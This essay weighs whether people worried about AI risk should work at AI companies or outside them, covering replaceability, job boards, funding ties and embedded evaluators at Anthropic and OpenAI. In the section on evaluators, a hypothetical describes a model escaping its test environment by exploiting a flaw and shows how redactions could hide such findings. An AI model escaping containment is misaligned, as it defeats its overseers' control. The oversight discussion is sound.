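Critics say that safety research can speed up the development of dangerous models. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much safety research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

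The organisation is much more negative about other jobs. It thinks most of them, including sales, design and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about the company's effect on the world. Most vacancies are of this kind, so the advice rules out most jobs that an ethics-minded engineer or recruiter might apply for.

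One more researcher may not speed up AI progress much. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the total. If progress rises in proportion, dangerous AI that would otherwise take ten years arrives about 15 hours sooner. This calculation treats all researchers as equal, although the few who design the largest training runs matter far more than the average author. By the same reasoning, one safety researcher would also do very little good.

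Another reason to join is to influence decisions. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) argues that people have far more influence inside a company than outside, and that an employee who resigns gets more attention than someone who says they could have worked there but chose not to. The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation supports the second point. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page for OpenAI staff, reports that employees who raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities won "meaningful clarifications and commitments".

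Influence over politics or publicity doesn't necessarily extend to releases, though. A new recruit will rarely have more authority than the ethics workers who had to persuade product managers. Many senior staff also already share the recruit's fears. 80,000 Hours says changing a company's culture should not be a big reason to take a job there. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, is wary of plans that depend on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

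A company job also teaches skills that are hard to learn elsewhere and provides contacts who can help with a later move. But an employee may gradually adopt the company's views because everyone nearby holds them. Those colleagues may already be unusually alike because of who applies, who is hired and who leaves. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. It has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who apply for safety jobs, so someone can be diverted into work they didn't want before they start.

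Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so he can compare his later opinions with them. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right. He also settled in advance that Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, and that he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

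Hiring respected people can also make a company look safer than it is. After Jan Leike left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) reported that AI workers care whether an employer takes risks seriously, and that Anthropic had gained most from this. A well-known safety researcher may therefore help Anthropic hire engineers who will work on making models more powerful.

Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by explaining how far he endorsed his new employer. He put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that Anthropic could be the company responsible. He also wrote that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a careful company at the frontier can publish evidence of danger and support regulation. But he didn't think his decision depended on that, because someone can do good work inside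 a harmful organisation. One reader commented that the post read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

Much of this disagreement depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's faults look fixable if the problem mainly requires care and competent operations, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if it is much harder than that. An applicant who expects the easier case has a good reason to help Anthropic, while one who expects the harder case may prefer to work on stopping all the companies.

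### Whether someone else would take the job

Applicants often tell themselves that if they refuse a job, the company will hire someone else. Halberstadt applies this argument to safety jobs, writing that the replacement will be just as able but won't care whether AI wipes out humanity.

To test the argument, compare two worlds. In one, the applicant takes the job and the replacement works elsewhere. In the other, the replacement takes the job and the applicant does their next-best work. The net effect of joining is the difference between them:

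N = J − R + E − A

J is the good the applicant would do in the job, R is the good the replacement would do in it, E is the good the replacement would do elsewhere, and A is the good the applicant would do in their next-best work. Any of these can be negative.

Suppose a safety researcher would reduce risk by 15 units at a company and do 5 units of harm by speeding up development, so J is 10. The replacement would reduce risk by 11 and do the same harm, so R is 6. The replacement's work elsewhere would be worth 2, and the applicant's next-best job, at a government institute, would be worth 5. The table shows how the answer changes when these invented numbers change.

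| Assumption | Calculation | Net effect of joining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 10 − 6 + 2 − 5 | +1 |
| The replacement cares little about safety and reduces risk by only 5 | 10 − 0 + 2 − 5 | +7 |
| The government job is worth 8 | 10 − 6 + 2 − 8 | −2 |
| The replacement would otherwise build stronger models for a rival | 10 − 6 − 4 − 5 | −5 |
| Safety work does 12 units of harm through speed | 3 − (−1) + 2 − 5 | +1 |
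| The company would leave the job empty | 10 − 5 | +5 |
| The company would leave the job empty, and the harm from speed is 12 | 3 − 5 | −2 |

When the harm from speed rises from 5 to 12, the answer stays at +1 because the replacement would do the same harm. This supports Halberstadt's view that the debate over whether safety work speeds up AI should affect which research people choose but not whether they apply. But if the job would otherwise stay empty, the same change turns +5 into −2. Safety organisations told MATS that they were short of senior researchers, so an experienced applicant may fill a job that would otherwise stay empty, though a beginner competing with hundreds of others probably wouldn't.

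80,000 Hours finds the replaceability argument (that someone else would do the job anyway) weak, at least as an excuse for harmful work. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate would. That is a reason to accept a safety job, but in a job that increases risk, being better at the work means doing more damage than the replacement would. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies can't find enough good people. Many people also think it is wrong to do harmful work even if someone else would otherwise do it.

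None of the four values can be measured with confidence, so the formula is more useful for finding which assumption decides the answer. The applicant could then investigate that assumption, for example by asking a hiring manager how long the job has been open and whether the last round produced a second candidate the company wanted to hire.

### The argument over advertising these jobs

Effective altruists have also argued about whether careers organisations should send people to these companies. In 2024 a critic on the movement's main online forum asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, because OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team and had used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. The critic thought some people might still do good there, but only with unusual skill and a clear plan, so a public job board was the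 wrong way to recruit them.

The person who ran the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively, but said that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The critic replied that OpenAI could call almost anything "alignment", and guessed that one listed research job was probably ordinary model development. Another participant thought that any listing made a job look approved, and that anyone who learned of OpenAI's vacancies only from the board was unlikely to contribute much there. 80,000 Hours reworded its disclaimers but kept listing the safety jobs.

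Both sides had a point. A good safety job can exist in a badly run company, but applicants will assume that an organisation famous for ethical careers advice has checked the job. The board's manager relied partly on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, including Preparedness. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team, but the company denied this. A careers organisation could protect applicants better by asking people who had taken the jobs whether the work matched the description.

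In 2023 the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed roles such as IT support at OpenAI and prompt engineering at Anthropic. The organisation removed one of the jobs he had flagged. Ellen also argued that safety research at these companies could do more harm than good. He wrote that engineers in older industries make a machine safe by first limiting what it is for, who uses it and where. In his view, AI companies want a product that does everything for everyone, so safety staff can never catch up, and the company can use their work to attract idealistic engineers and avoid stricter laws.

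One reader answered that even safety staff with little power could be useful. They would know what the company was doing, could raise concerns with colleagues over lunch, and would leave a written record of their objections. They would also be in place if the company's internal politics changed. Ellen accepted that this might justify the jobs if some staff actually exposed bad practice, but he doubted that people who had kept quiet so far would ever speak up.

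Since then, employees at several companies have signed open letters and a few have resigned publicly, so Ellen was too pessimistic about whether insiders would speak up. OpenAI also slowed its Astra model over cyber risks, but the companies have continued to build more powerful models. His argument about limiting a product's uses is harder to answer, since general-purpose models have become more general. The argument applies less to staff who work on restricting what those models may do.

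### Work outside the companies

Outside jobs have become easier to find. 80,000 Hours lists the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and university groups. Advocacy organisations are another option, and those that criticised OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 do varied work. Encode campaigned for SB 53, and the Midas Project later accused OpenAI of breaking it.

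The table gives the usual arrangements, although individual organisations differ.

| Employer | Main work | Who usually pays | What can limit criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advocacy group | Campaigning, and checking companies' promises | Foundations and individual donors | Donors who like a particular company or own its shares |
| Evaluator | Testing models and safeguards | Grants and donations, sometimes company fees | A company can refuse access |
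| University | Research and teaching | Governments and foundations, sometimes companies | The need for computing power or unreleased models |
| Government institute | Testing models and advising officials | Taxpayers | Ministers' priorities and confidentiality rules |

Advocates can work largely from public documents, so a company can withhold little that they need. An evaluator needs access to models, and has to weigh whether to criticize a company harshly and risk losing the chance to test its next model. A government institute can sometimes rely on the state's powers for access, but a change of government may alter what it is allowed to investigate.

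Writing for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues for outside pressure in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* He says the public as a whole can probably affect the outcome more than the AI companies can. Most Americans, Europeans and Australians already worry about the pace of AI, he writes, but the issue doesn't yet matter enough to them. He thinks that if it did, the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of specialised machines.

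If Wiblin is right, a campaigner who gets voters to care more could achieve more than another safety researcher at Anthropic. But his argument is about millions of people acting together, and a single campaigner may change very few votes. Even a government that slowed its own country's companies might fail to get other countries to do the same.

### Money and the independence of critics

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research. OpenAI has also offered grants for research on making superhuman systems safe. Britain's Alignment Project draws on governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropists.

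A researcher funded by OpenAI can still criticise the company, but may hesitate to do so shortly before applying for the next grant. A large foundation with no link to a company can have a similar effect. If one funder supports most of a field, researchers will tend to choose questions that interest the funder, and few will want to argue publicly that it has wasted its money.

Anthropic's stock market listing could make the companies' staff much more important donors. By TechCrunch's estimate, the shares staff have pledged are worth nearly 70 times the $336 million from Open Philanthropy, although much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. Pollard reports that Anthropic has separately pledged 5% of its shares and that non-profits are preparing to expand.

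Suppose an advocacy group receives a third of its budget from Anthropic employees and then finds that the company broke a safety promise. Reporting this probably won't lower the share price enough to affect the donations. The greater risk is offending the donors, who may know the people the group accuses. Selling donated shares immediately protects the group from a fall in the price, but doesn't make future donations more certain.

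*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has conflicts of interest because it has grown too close to AI companies, and that its beliefs make it too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

There is good evidence of conflicts of interest. Even the main careers advice on this question has a connection to Anthropic. In a note to its article, 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

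Other critics object to where the money goes. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists' donations increasingly go to other effective altruists. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, dislikes that Anthropic's listing made many people with ties to effective altruism rich. Such ties can create pressure to keep quiet, but they don't prove that anyone has.

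In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) makes a related accusation about beliefs, writing that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce, so some of them could in principle accept a future without humans if the AIs were happy enough. It is unknown how many people at the companies think this way. By contrast, Carlsmith, who came to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone.

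Nobody from the movement seems to have answered Williams in detail. The closest thing to a reply is eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report on the movement's response to accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. It describes Dario Amodei as a key early figure in the movement who now denies any link. His denial does little to answer Williams, because many of Anthropic's employees and donors would still have ties to the movement even if he had none.

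A better reply is that people close to the movement still criticise the companies. 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid most jobs at the companies, and Wiblin wants voters to press governments to act. Safety advocates also attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, a month before the listing, but the new money had not yet reached charities. Researchers could test Williams's claim about the industry's influence by comparing what groups publish about Anthropic before and after they receive large gifts from its staff, using similar groups without such gifts as a control.

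Replacing effective altruists with other critics would also mean losing some technical expertise. Some of the people who best understand how frontier models work have worked at the companies or taken money from the movement. A group that refused to hire them would be more independent but might miss technical problems. Disclosing donations and keeping donors out of decisions about particular companies would address part of the concern about independence while keeping that expertise.

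### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside a company without being its employees. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

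The following month OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| | Company safety researcher | Embedded evaluator | Outside critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to unreleased models | Usually, depending on the job | Yes, within the agreement | Rarely |
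| Who decides what they publish about the work | The company | The evaluator, subject to redactions and sometimes delays | The critic |
| Main source of pressure | Pay, shares and colleagues | Losing the agreement | Losing donors or being ignored |

These arrangements remove some of the objections to a company job. METR pays its own staff, so their pay doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, and they can describe problems that an employee would have to keep secret. A formal agreement also makes it clearer what employees may share with METR. This matters because employees can lose their jobs over what they share, as happened when OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

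The evaluators are less independent than the comparison with bank examiners implies. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them because it dislikes a report. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably choose not to renew the agreements. METR now works inside both companies, which lets it compare them but also gives it two relationships to protect.

The effect of a redaction depends on what the company removes. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model escaped its test environment in three of 40 attempts by exploiting a particular flaw. The company could remove the name of the flaw for security and leave the finding intact, but if it removed "three of 40", readers couldn't judge how serious the problem was. Evaluators could help readers check for this by stating how many passages the company removed and what kind of information each contained. Delaying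 the report can do as much damage as redacting it if the company releases the model first.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an article for AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil argues that letting companies choose their own evaluators creates a conflict of interest, and he proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money, so it would have a reason to examine the company's safeguards carefully. This should work best for harms that an insurer could pay for. No insurer could cover a disaster that killed millions of people, so its financial incentive would not extend to the worst risks.

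Embedded evaluation is an attractive compromise for someone torn between joining a company and criticising it, but Anthropic's programme covers only six people. Before accepting such a job, an applicant should ask who can end the evaluator's access, how long the company can delay a report, and whether the evaluator has ever published something the company wanted to keep out.

### Pressure on outside critics

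Companies can put direct pressure on outside critics. The clearest documented case is OpenAI's subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode. Whatever the company's reasons, answering a subpoena takes time and money that a small advocacy group may not have. Critics also face opponents with much larger budgets, as the industry's spending on the 2026 midterm elections showed, although some of that money, including Anthropic's, supported the critics' side.

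Forlini reports that the Trump administration has also attacked safety advocates, accusing effective altruism of promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the accusation a distraction from growing public concern. The movement is therefore accused of being too hostile to the industry and, by Williams, of being too close to it. Advocates with no ties to the movement may still face both accusations.

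Suspicion can also affect government hiring, as the disputes over Paul Christiano and Collin Burns suggest. Two prominent appointments are weak evidence of how the government treats applicants for ordinary research jobs. But 80,000 Hours recommended the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before Burns lost his post there. A candidate with ties to Anthropic like Burns's should now ask about political approval before giving up another job.

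### What happens if critics stay out

If one critic refuses a job, the company hires someone else or leaves the job empty for a while. But 300 refusals might remove about a tenth of the people a company could hire for its most important technical work, based on Wiblin's figure of a few thousand experts. The company would then probably have to pay more, hire less skilled people or work more slowly.

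If people worried about AI turned down company jobs, those who joined would be the least troubled by the danger. They would raise fewer objections and might resign less readily, and managers could more easily believe that everyone agreed with them. Outsiders would lose colleagues inside the companies who could tell them when a public claim was misleading. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that information, and disclosure laws could provide more, at least for released models.

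A boycott would help outside organisations hire people who now go to Anthropic for several times the pay. Governments in particular need staff who can tell whether a company's test results are any good. If nearly all safety researchers join the companies, few experts will be left who can contradict the companies in public. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already have too much of the field's talent and that he was adding to the problem.

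The value of one more person at a company or an oversight body depends on who already works there. A company's first safety researcher may change more than Anthropic's hundredth, if the company's managers listen. A government institute where no one has trained a large model might gain more from hiring someone who has than Anthropic would.

Someone who joins can make it easier to leave later. Halberstadt recommends that recruits publish their red lines before they start, so that others will notice if a recruit stays after the company crosses one. A useful red line describes something the recruit will be able to observe, such as the company releasing a model after its safety team has formally asked for a delay.

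People who are still undecided may do better to start outside the companies. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and evaluators may be wary of people who have worked for an AI company, particularly if they still own its shares. Companies readily hire from government and fellowships such as MATS. An applicant who spends two years at an evaluator can probably still join a company afterwards, with a better idea of which one deserves their help.
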